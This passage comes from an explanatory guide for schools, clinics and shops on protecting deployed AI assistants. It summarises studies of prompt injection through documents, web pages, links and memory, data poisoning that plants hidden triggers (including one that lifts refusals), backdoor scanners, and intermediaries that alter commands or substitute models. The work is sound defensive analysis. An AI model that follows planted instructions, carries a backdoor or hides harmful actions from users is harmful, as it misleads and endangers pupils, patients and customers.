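Neither study found an attacker using forged or planted messages to change a stranger's conversation. Some visitors had probably misused chatbots in their own sessions. Kaya and colleagues suspect such misuse is why the most popular plugin's new prompts forbid coding.

### Keeping the record on the server

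The simplest defence is never to accept the history from the browser. With a school's maths tutor, each turn would work like this:

1. The browser sends only the pupil's new message and a conversation number.
2. The server checks that the pupil who is logged in owns that conversation.
3. The server labels the new text as a user message, whatever label the browser gave it.
4. The server loads the earlier messages from its own store and adds the system prompt.
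5. When the model replies, the server saves the reply before sending it to the page.

The second step, checking who owns each conversation, is easy to overlook. If the server accepts any valid conversation number, an intruder who guesses one could add messages to a pupil's chat. Some model providers can store the conversation history instead, which suits a small operator, but the operator's software still has to make this check.

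Keeping the conversation history on the server does not protect it from someone who breaks into the server's database. The operator can detect changes to the history with fingerprints, as it can for its system prompt. The server computes a fingerprint of the whole history after each turn and again before the next one. If the two differ, it discards the altered history and restores the last good copy. The operator has to keep the fingerprints out of reach of anyone who can edit the history.

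Giovanny and colleagues tested this method by altering the stored history in 126 sessions on each of two models. The check caught every change without a false alarm. That result follows from the mathematics, so the comparison with older defences is more informative. Four older defences, which look for suspicious text or rearrange the prompt, caught only 10% of the altered histories and flagged 35 to 50% of harmless sessions. A clinic that used one of them would interrupt many patients and still miss most tampering with its records.

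If the history has to stay in the browser, the server can attach a code to every message. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that only someone with the secret key can compute. For message number $n$ in conversation $c$, with role $r_n$ and text $m_n$, the server computes

$$t_n = \mathrm{MAC}_K(c,\, n,\, r_n,\, m_n,\, t_{n-1}),$$

where $K$ is a key that never leaves the server and $t_{n-1}$ is the previous message's code. A visitor who turns a user message into a system message changes $r_n$, so the code no longer matches. Including $c$ stops him from copying a genuine message out of another conversation, and including $n$ and $t_{n-1}$ stops him from reordering messages or removing one from the middle. He could still delete the most recent messages and continue from an earlier point, unless the server remembers the latest number. An operator that has to remember this much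 might as well store the whole conversation.

These checks confirm that the history matches what the server recorded, but not that its contents are true or harmless. If a compromised learning platform submits a message under a pupil's login, the server will record it as hers and protect it like any other. Giovanny and colleagues split false claims into fragments that looked harmless individually, and none of their checks raised an alarm in 120 such sessions. The models adopted the claims in some, but fewer than half, of these sessions.

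An operator can make planted messages easier to find by giving each integration its own key and recording which integration submitted each message. The page should also show users the complete stored conversation, so that a patient might notice a message she did not write. This does not help if an intruder has compromised the page, because the intruder then controls what she sees.

### Fresh sessions and reminders of the role

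Starting a new conversation removes everything planted in the old one, as long as nothing carries over. Waiting for the effect to wear off is a poor alternative, because planted preferences did not fade over ten turns. A shared tablet should start a new conversation whenever the user changes, and a clinic could start one for each appointment. But a patient may then have to repeat a painful story. A summary of the old conversation would spare her that, but both summaries and memory notes could carry the planted text into the new one.

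The new session should take its persona from the system prompt, not from a description in the old chat. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes the two because a conversation can still contain a persona that is no longer in the system-level instructions.

Long conversations can also weaken a persona without any attacker. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Judges scored the symptoms in the students' messages from 0 to 54. Some students received reminders of their role during the conversation. The table shows the average scores and how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline from the point where reminders could take effect.

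| Reminder | Score at start | Score at end | Slowed the decline by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| The same two sentences each time | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full persona description | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| A correction written for the drift observed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

A separate model wrote the correction by comparing recent messages with earlier ones and describing in a few sentences what had changed. The correction worked far better than the others but requires regular measurement of the persona, which costs money. The two general reminders used a fixed schedule. Sending them only when the judges detected drift worked no better overall, so a small operator can simply repeat the persona description every few turns.

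The effect on a real tutor may be different. Over 100 turns in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic personas became less hostile and cold ones became warmer, as both moved back towards the model's default manner. A friendly tutor might therefore keep most of its friendliness, while a rule that goes against the default, such as never giving the finished answer, could weaken sooner. Clinics have a further reason for care, because research summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found drift especially likely in long conversations with vulnerable users.

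Leins and colleagues did not include an attacker in their study, and the warnings that Sandhan and colleagues tested failed against a large enough attack. Reminders can help keep a genuine conversation on course. But if the history check fails, the server should restore the last good copy of the conversation or start a new session, because a reminder would leave the planted messages in the context.

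## Controlling what enters through documents, web pages and memory

Keeping the conversation history on the operator's own server stops strangers from adding messages to it. But, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains, people without access to any conversation can still plant text in the history by writing a course file, customer review or web page that the assistant reads.

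### How one document reaches many users

Before anyone asks a question, retrieval software usually splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a pupil asks her school's maths tutor how to add fractions, the software computes an embedding for her question, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and copies them into the context. Web search selects pages in other ways, but it also puts somebody else's text into the context.

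This ranking measures similarity rather than trustworthiness, so a stranger's passage can rank above one written by the head of maths. A planted passage affects every user whose question retrieves it, and the attacker doesn't need to know who will ask or when.

The planted text may contain an instruction, such as a hidden line telling the tutor to recommend a paid app, or false content, such as a wrong method in a worksheet. Training a model to rank its sources helps against planted instructions but does little against false content, which has no instruction to ignore.

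### A false web page about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily false content could change chatbots' answers. He published an article on his little-visited website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put him first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI* that ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. The page contained only invented facts and no instructions to a model, so this was not prompt injection.

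The test was easier because almost nobody searches for its subject, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out, so Germain's page had hardly any competition. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put herself first, the chatbot she tested still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was untrue.

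A single page therefore has the most influence when few others cover the subject. An AI tutor that searches the web for Pythagoras' theorem will find thousands of pages that agree, but when a patient asks a clinic's assistant about a new supplement, it may find only the manufacturer's page.

Germain also found real cases in which some AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial advice came from sponsored articles. This misleading content reached users, but he did not report that anyone was harmed by acting on it. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

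### Injected text in medical advice

The most cited figures on prompt injection in health care come from a simulation in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025). In each of its 12 scenarios, a patient asks a model for treatment advice. The injected text promoted unsuitable or dangerous treatments, from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In the most dangerous scenarios, the injected text cited invented studies and guidelines.

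Each dialogue had six turns. The researchers' own code added the injected text to the patient's request at turn 3, the model recommended a treatment at turn 4, and the patient then asked about safety. The team ran every scenario three times with the injected text and three times without it on each of three small commercial models, for a total of 216 dialogues.

The models gave an unsafe recommendation at turn 4 in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%) with the injected text, and in at most 4 of 108 without it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave one in every injected dialogue. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 but refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. At turn 6, after the question about safety, 69.4% of the injected dialogues still contained the unsafe advice.

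In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, using code that imitated a compromised browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five.

No third party planted text in this study, and no patients took part. It measured what happens once hostile text is in the context, but not how often such text gets there. The text was part of the patient's message. Well-designed software would label a retrieved leaflet as a tool result, so the rates may differ for documents. Newer models may also be more resistant to such text.

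The invented guidelines are still relevant to any clinic whose assistant searches the web. A model cannot verify from a well-formatted abstract that the study exists. Advice based on an invented study looks like ordinary advice, so Lee, Jun and colleagues argue that stopping the injection is better than filtering the replies.

### How memory makes one exposure last

If an assistant has no memory, a planted page affects only the conversation that retrieved it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that an attack on an assistant with memory does not have to work immediately. The assistant only has to save the text and retrieve it later. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) showed in laboratory tests that one document can plant a false memory that steers later conversations.

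Saved text can also lose the evidence of its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an assistant may summarise a web page and save the result as if it were the user's own history. Suppose a page claims that pupils on a certain course may see full solutions. An AI tutor that reads the page might save a note that the pupil it is helping is allowed full solutions. A teacher who reads the note later would see nothing hostile and might assume a colleague had approved it.

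In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies had tried to plant memories in users' AI assistants, a practice it called AI recommendation poisoning. The companies use "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages and links in emails. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant, such as Copilot or ChatGPT, with a message already filled in. The message contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

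Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools, marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers, made the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft observed attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any recommendation changed or anyone was harmed. Its examples of harm, such as a business that loses its reserves in cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft said results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on Copilot.

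The buttons targeted people's personal assistants, but a clinic's or shop's assistant has the same weakness if a link can fill in a message for the user. The operator can set the assistant to ignore any text that arrives in a link. An operator that needs prefilled messages can show the text, wait for the user to press send, and never save a memory from that message.

### Limiting and marking sources

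The safest choice is to let the assistant read only sources that the operator has approved. The assistant then never fetches a page that an attacker has planted elsewhere, however cleverly it is worded, so the attacker has to get into an approved source. A list of approved websites is weaker than a list of approved documents, because a site's owner can change a page after the review and many sites include comments from strangers.

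A clinic has to pay a clinician to check each leaflet, and to check it again when medical guidance changes. A school's assistant can't use recent news or anything teachers haven't uploaded. A shop's assistant can no longer summarise customer reviews, although the shop can still show them beside the chat.

An operator that needs outside text can mark it as untrusted, for example by putting special characters around it and telling the model not to follow instructions inside it. Marking takes little effort and is worth doing, but it gives little protection against a determined attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, raised the success rate of attacks against such methods from about 1% to over 95% by adapting the attacks to the defence.

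Filters are meant to remove planted instructions before the model reads them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters and other defences, first against a fixed attack and then against one that a language model rewrote over six rounds. The attacker saw only whether each version had worked. An attack succeeded if the assistant took an action the attacker wanted, such as sending a payment. The table gives results for assistants built on GPT-4o-mini.

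| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Removes text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Removes text that looks like an injection | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to clean the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard would look perfect if a vendor reported only the first column. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed so much harmless text that assistants completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. A shop could lose more sales to the filter than to attackers. Results also depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard let through only 4.6% of adaptive attacks.

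Developers' own tests of a defence may be less demanding. *SIEVE* (2025) reports that attacks on its own system succeeded 7.5% of the time after the attacker adapted them, up from 5.94%. The attacker knew the system's scoring rules but could rewrite each attack only once.

### Removing the power to act

If some planted text will always get through, the operator can still limit its effects. Under the strictest rule, once outside text enters a conversation, the software turns off every tool that could send a message, spend money, change a record or write to memory. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so planted text cannot bypass it by manipulating the model.

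Ma and colleagues tested less strict versions, including Progent and ROPE, which allow only the actions that a user's request calls for. The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. Progent and ROPE each lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, but some of the researchers who ran the tests also developed ROPE. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of information came from, protected best overall but lowered the completion rate most on four of the five models.

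Vague requests were the most dangerous. The adaptive attack beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time when the user let a document determine what the assistant did, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list, and 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and its details. A shop can therefore reduce its risk by offering a "return this order" button instead of letting its assistant carry out whatever instructions are in a forwarded email.

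Limits on an assistant's actions are necessary partly because users may not notice that anything went wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant took a harmful action and its reply hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

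The researchers treat those rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. The rates therefore don't estimate how often real assistants fail. The contest now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. An operator can ask its vendor how the model it uses did in the latest round.

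The strict rule inconveniences users. A customer who asks a shop's assistant to compare reviews and then order the best kettle would have to place the order on an ordinary checkout page. The rule restricts tutoring and wellbeing assistants less, because they rarely need to do anything except talk. But it also protects their users less, because a false or biased answer can do harm without the assistant taking any action.

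### Controlling what memory keeps

An operator can ask users to confirm each memory before the assistant saves it. The request should show the exact note and its source, because a note that has lost its source may look like something the user once said. A shopper can easily confirm a shoe size, but a pupil may click "yes" to everything, and a clinic shouldn't ask a distressed patient to approve memories in the middle of a conversation. It is also hard to test in a laboratory how well confirmation stops attackers, because that depends on how carefully real users read.

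Software can track origins more reliably. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that attaches a permanent record of origin to each memory, so that text from outside can never authorise an important action. In a test with eight models, the defence blocked all 1,152 attack attempts, while an assistant without it did what the attacker wanted 38.2% of the time. Both completed the same number of ordinary tasks. The attacks were copies of published ones and were not tailored to this defence.

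That perfect score applies only to the assistants' actions. Planted memories still biased their answers under every defence in the study, including this one, which is not designed to prevent such bias. A clinic would therefore gain little from this defence alone.

Another approach is to have a model judge each memory when the assistant retrieves it. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of this and three other defences when nobody is attacking. The check dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped memories and judged 48 unobjectionable and 26 relevant to the question. Dropping those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases, and Bhowmik found no measurable fall in overall accuracy.

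A clinic should not rely on that average alone, because a memory the check drops could record a drug allergy. Bhowmik suggests that the model might judge better if it were also given the question and the original conversation, but did not test this. Checking each message before the assistant saved anything from it caused fewer false alarms, blocking 0.4% of messages. Together, the two checks increased the assistant's token use by 4.5%.

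Memories should also expire, because time alone does not weaken a planted one. In the tests of origin records, planted memories still worked 51 to 61% of the time on unprotected assistants after up to eight other sessions. A shop could delete notes after a month and lose little. A clinic's assistant always needs access to facts such as allergies, so the clinic should keep them in the medical record, which staff maintain, and let the assistant read them from there.

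Finally, users and staff need to be able to see and delete what the assistant remembers. Microsoft advises people to check their saved memories and remove any they don't recognise, which they can do in Copilot's settings. A school could let pupils and teachers view the same list, but a patient may want some notes hidden from the clinic's reception staff.

### A school tutor that reads uploads and the web

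Suppose the maths tutor can search worksheets that teachers upload and, if it finds nothing suitable, the open web. The school could arrange it like this:

1. Teachers upload files from their own accounts. The software keeps only the visible text, which removes hidden lines, and records who uploaded it and when.
2. A second teacher checks any worksheet that came from outside the school. A file downloaded from a stranger's website is still a stranger's text, even if a colleague uploads it.
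3. The tutor searches the approved worksheets first. The software labels what it finds as a tool result and never adds it to the system prompt, a mistake that several plugins made with scraped web pages.
4. If the tutor needs the web, a separate model with no tools, no memory and no information about the pupil reads the pages and returns a short summary with links. The pupil sees that this part came from the web.
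5. From then on, the software blocks the tutor from saving memories or sending messages in that conversation. Separate software still checks the pupil's own messages for signs of distress and alerts the named teacher.
6. Memory consists of fixed fields, such as a topic and a score from 1 to 5, which the software fills in from the pupil's quiz results. The tutor cannot save free text, and everything expires at the end of term.

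A rough calculation with assumed inputs shows why the memory rule matters. If 5% of the tutor's 120 daily conversations use the web and a planted page turns up in one in twenty of those, it affects 0.3 conversations a day, or 9 over 30 school days. If the tutor could save free text, and each of those conversations left a false note with a different pupil, nine pupils would have false notes. If each pupil uses the tutor on one school day in five, the nine would have about $9 \times 0.2 \times 60 = 108$ more conversations in the next 60 school days. The false notes could affect all of these conversations, even if the page had disappeared, but would affect none if the tutor could save only fixed fields.

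The main drawback is the time it takes teachers. If staff upload 40 worksheets a week and each check takes five minutes, checking all of them would take more than three hours. If a quarter come from outside and staff check only those, it would take 50 minutes.

These rules do not stop false content. Both teachers may miss a wrong method in a worksheet, and the model that summarises web pages may repeat their errors. The school can reduce the second risk by requiring two independent sources for anything from the web, though copied pages may look independent. Since only about six conversations a day would use the web, the school might reasonably do without it and have the tutor send those pupils to a teacher.

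## Verifying the model and the services that deliver it

A school can approve every word of its AI tutor's instructions, conversations and worksheets and still get altered replies. Someone may have altered the model's weights, or a company that carries the messages may change them in transit. Most schools and clinics can't inspect the weights or the delivery services because they rent access to a model, often through a vendor that rents it from another company.

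### Models that change on one subject only

During training, a model's weights adjust until its predictions fit its training texts. If some of those texts always follow a certain phrase with a certain kind of reply, the model learns that link too. Planting such texts is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase or subject, the trigger, is in the context. A wellbeing assistant with a backdoor tied to one medicine could talk sensibly about sleep and exam stress all year, because neither subject is the trigger.

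Someone with access to the finished model can also edit its file. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted false medical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same.

Suppliers themselves sometimes change a model's behaviour on selected subjects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model with a second one to find the prompts on which they differ most. When the suspect model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two differed most on questions about politically sensitive topics in China. The researchers attribute this to deliberate censorship added after the initial training. A school that builds a history tutor on such a model may pass the censorship on to pupils without knowing it.

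### How few poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size tested, while 100 were not. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models trained on 250 of them produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on so much text.

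For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. Fine-tuning is the stage to check when a clinic's vendor adapts a model using conversations written by contractors, since any contractor could add poisoned examples.

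Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that any user would notice. Subtly bad advice might take more documents to teach. The researchers did not attack a deployed assistant or test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text, at a speed that varied with how they had planted it.

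Poisoned training data can also make a model give false information without any trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this for medicine in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to TechSpot, they added false AI-written medical articles to the Pile, a popular training dataset, in fields that included general medicine and neurosurgery. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical content. Common medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned, so a clinic can't treat a vendor's high benchmark scores as evidence of a clean model.

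AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, also describes the attack as simulated. The attack involved no patients and is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a commercial medical model. NYU Langone's account lists GPT-4 among the targets, which is hard to reconcile with an attack on a training dataset, because outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4 from scratch.

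The same team built a check that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The check works on any model, regardless of how the false statement got there, so it is also useful against planted documents. But because it only checks facts, it would miss an assistant that encourages patients to depend on it.

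### Signed model files and records of origin

An operator or vendor that runs the model on its own servers can check the model file against a fingerprint signed by the supplier, as with a signed system prompt. This detects changes made to the weights on a download site or on the server's disk. Because the fingerprint covers every weight, the check detects even a change that affects the model's behavior on only one rare subject.

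A signature shows only that the supplier released the file. If the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, the supplier would sign the poisoned model in good faith. The signature also stops applying once a vendor fine-tunes the model or compresses it to save money, because either step produces a new file. The vendor then has to sign its own version and keep the original for comparison.

A record of origin can fill part of this gap. It lists the model that the vendor started from, the datasets used at each stage, who ran the training and the fingerprint of each resulting file. If somebody later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, a clinic can look up whether its assistant used it. But the record's value depends on how honest and detailed its writers are. An entry for a large collection of web pages, for example, wouldn't show whether 250 of them were poisoned.

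An operator that rents a closed model can't do any of this, because the provider never hands over the file. The operator has to trust the provider's internal checks or test the model's behaviour.

### Scanning for hidden triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner has the model generate text without a prompt and collects recurring fragments. It then ranks the fragments by how closely their effects on the model's outputs and internal attention match those of a trigger.

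*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner missed 5 of 41 models trained to produce one fixed output after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the actual rate could be as high as 21%. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, a more varied behaviour, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights.

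The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, but a third party trying to mislead patients or pupils might well choose a subject as the trigger. The researchers who found the censorship in Qwen tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. They let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text stood out when they applied their own method, which compares the model with a second one, so the two methods may work better together.

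Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it is answering. In models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, simple detectors could tell almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to act. Specialised retraining has also weakened backdoors when the people doing it did not know the trigger, while ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them. All these methods need access to the model's weights. A school that rents its AI tutor can instead ask the vendor which scan it ran, on which version, and what kinds of trigger the scan could have missed.

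### Intermediaries that tamper with commands

A sound model does not protect users if another service changes its replies before delivery. An intermediary can read and rewrite every message, even if each connection is encrypted, because it decrypts messages before forwarding them.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reported tests of 428 intermediaries that resell or share access to models. The researchers bought access to 28 through online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid intermediary and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, the commands that a model sends for software to carry out. Seventeen intermediaries used cloud passwords that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency planted for the same purpose.

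The study found this tampering in working services that anyone could have used. But it measured changes to commands, and does not show that any intermediary altered advice to a patient or pupil. The same access would allow that, and a reworded sentence would be harder to spot than a changed command. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that the study also didn't follow what happened to software that received an altered reply. The rate of 9 in 428, about 2%, should not be taken as an estimate for the companies that supply schools and clinics, because the sample was mostly free, informal services.

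Some of the intermediaries would have passed a short trial by an operator, such as twenty test messages. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one began changing commands only after 50 requests, and another changed them only when the user's software ran commands without asking for approval.

A request may also pass through several intermediaries, but the operator sees only the first. To test how easily this happens, the researchers set up poorly secured relays, and strangers began routing traffic through them. The relays processed about two billion tokens and exposed 99 passwords or keys. An honest intermediary may therefore be passing messages to a dishonest one. Attackers can also compromise well-known software. In March 2026, they inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, which many developers use to connect to models. The code could read every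 request and reply on the affected systems.

A newer study of commercial services was more reassuring about injected code. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 intermediaries that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They found no confirmed injection in 3,332 replies to harmless requests for code and installation help. But they sent each request on its own, so the test could have missed changes that appear only in long conversations.

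In their billing checks, five intermediaries reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider's own service did for identical requests. This finding matters more to an operator worried about hidden instructions, because the intermediaries could have added text to the context. The surplus could instead be a matter of accounting, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right. Even 4,200 tokens would hold a system prompt of about 3,000 words, so an operator that sees such a surplus should ask what it contains. A matching count is less informative, because the intermediary reports the figure and could subtract whatever it added.

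### Gateways that deliver a different model

An intermediary can also change an assistant by sending users' messages to a cheaper model, probably to save money, but that motive doesn't help a patient who gets worse advice.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes GateScope, a tool built to detect such substitutions. It sends 55 questions on maths, science, geography and recent events, and records features of each answer such as its correctness, length and number of reasoning steps. A classifier trained on replies from the providers' own services then predicts which model wrote each answer. When the researchers requested GPT-5 from the official service, the classifier attributed 97% of the replies to GPT-5. Nine of the ten commercial gateways they tested offered that model. The figure was at least 92%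 for four of these gateways, but 48%, 35% and 13% for the three lowest.

GateScope also tests whether an assistant keeps its persona. Each test conversation gives the model an identity and a user's preference, changes the preference midway, and asks about both at the end of 25 turns. Through the official service, GPT-4o passed both final checks in all five conversations. Through one gateway, it passed one check in only one conversation and the other in two. That gateway may have used a weaker model or silently dropped earlier messages to save tokens. GPT-4o-mini usually failed both checks even through the official service, so an operator needs to test its own model through that service before blaming a gateway.

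Medical answers can be much less accurate when a model is accessed through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what it calls shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known models without saying where they get it. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs tested. Of 24 models offered by those three services, 11 failed a test that tries to identify a model from its replies. The paper treats these results as evidence, but not proof, that the services substituted other models, since different settings or an unstable service can also change replies.

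Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such services. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and four services had closed by the time the study appeared. A clinic using one of these services could suddenly lose its assistant and have nobody to hold responsible.

A low price is a weak warning sign. Wu and colleagues found that answers differed from the official model's at seven of ten intermediaries that charged less than the official price, and at two of ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Results also changed over time. One intermediary's GPT-6 Astra matched the official version in the first round, but its accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower when the researchers retested it 11 to 18 days later. A clinic that tests a service only before signing the contract could miss such a change.

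### Testing whether two services run the same model

A model's wording varies from one reply to the next, so two services can run the same model and still give different replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether replies from two services differ more than replies from a single service do.

The operator sends the same prompts several times to a trusted reference, such as the provider's own service, and to the service under test. It then measures how similar the replies are. For two replies $y$ and $y'$, the simplest useful measure is the share of positions at which they have the same character:

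$$k(y, y') = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length and the software pads shorter replies. The distance between the two sets, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}.$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between pairs of replies from the reference, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the same average for the service under test, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average when each pair has one reply from each service. All pairs answer the same prompt. If both services run the same model, the distance should be close to zero.

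Suppose a school asks its maths model to say in one word what a stuck pupil should do next. The official service replies "draw" three times and "read" once, while the intermediary returns "read" three times and "draw" once. The two words match only in their third letter, so their similarity is 0.25, while identical words score 1. The average similarity is 0.625 between replies from the same service and 0.531 between replies from different services. The distance is $0.625 + 0.625 - 2 \times 0.531$, or about 0.19.

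To find out whether a distance of 0.19 is large, the school pools the eight replies and splits them at random into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible splits, 34 give a distance of at least 0.19. A difference this large would occur by chance about half the time, so four replies from each service are no evidence of a substitution. If the same proportions held over 40 replies from each service, fewer than one random split in 10,000 would give a distance that large.

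In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of runs, with false alarms limited to 5%. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but detected swaps between close relatives, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1, only about three-quarters of the time. Using prompts unrelated to code, it could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of computer code. This is encouraging for detecting altered weights, but Gao and colleagues did not try the test on a model with a hidden trigger.

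In summer 2024, the researchers then audited 31 commercial services for four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different model's would. A flagged service may only have compressed the model or used different settings. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

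An intermediary that replaces only some replies is harder to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated this for their test, which compares how many factual questions each service answers correctly. When they replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a much weaker model, the test detected the substitution every time. When they used GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company, the test detected the substitution 4% of the time with a quarter of the answers replaced and 78% of the time with half replaced. These rates are probably optimistic, because the simulation drew on the same replies that the researchers had used to choose the questions.

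An operator that compares a plugin's replies with those of a reference model has to keep everything else equal. If the plugin adds a system prompt that the reference doesn't receive, the replies will differ even though the model is the same. The test messages should also look like ordinary traffic and arrive at varied times, because an intermediary that recognises a test can send it to the right model.

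### What each safeguard proves

Operators often hear these safeguards described simply as "verification", but each one answers a different question.

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File signature | The model file is the one its supplier signed | Poisoned training data; a host that loads another file |
| Pinned version | The provider has undertaken to serve one dated version | The operator has only the provider's word, and an intermediary can ignore the request |
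| Direct connection to the provider | No intermediary can read or change messages between the operator's server and the provider | Changes by the provider, in the operator's software or on the user's page |
| Hardware attestation | A known program is running in protected hardware | Flaws in that program; weights or services outside the protected part |
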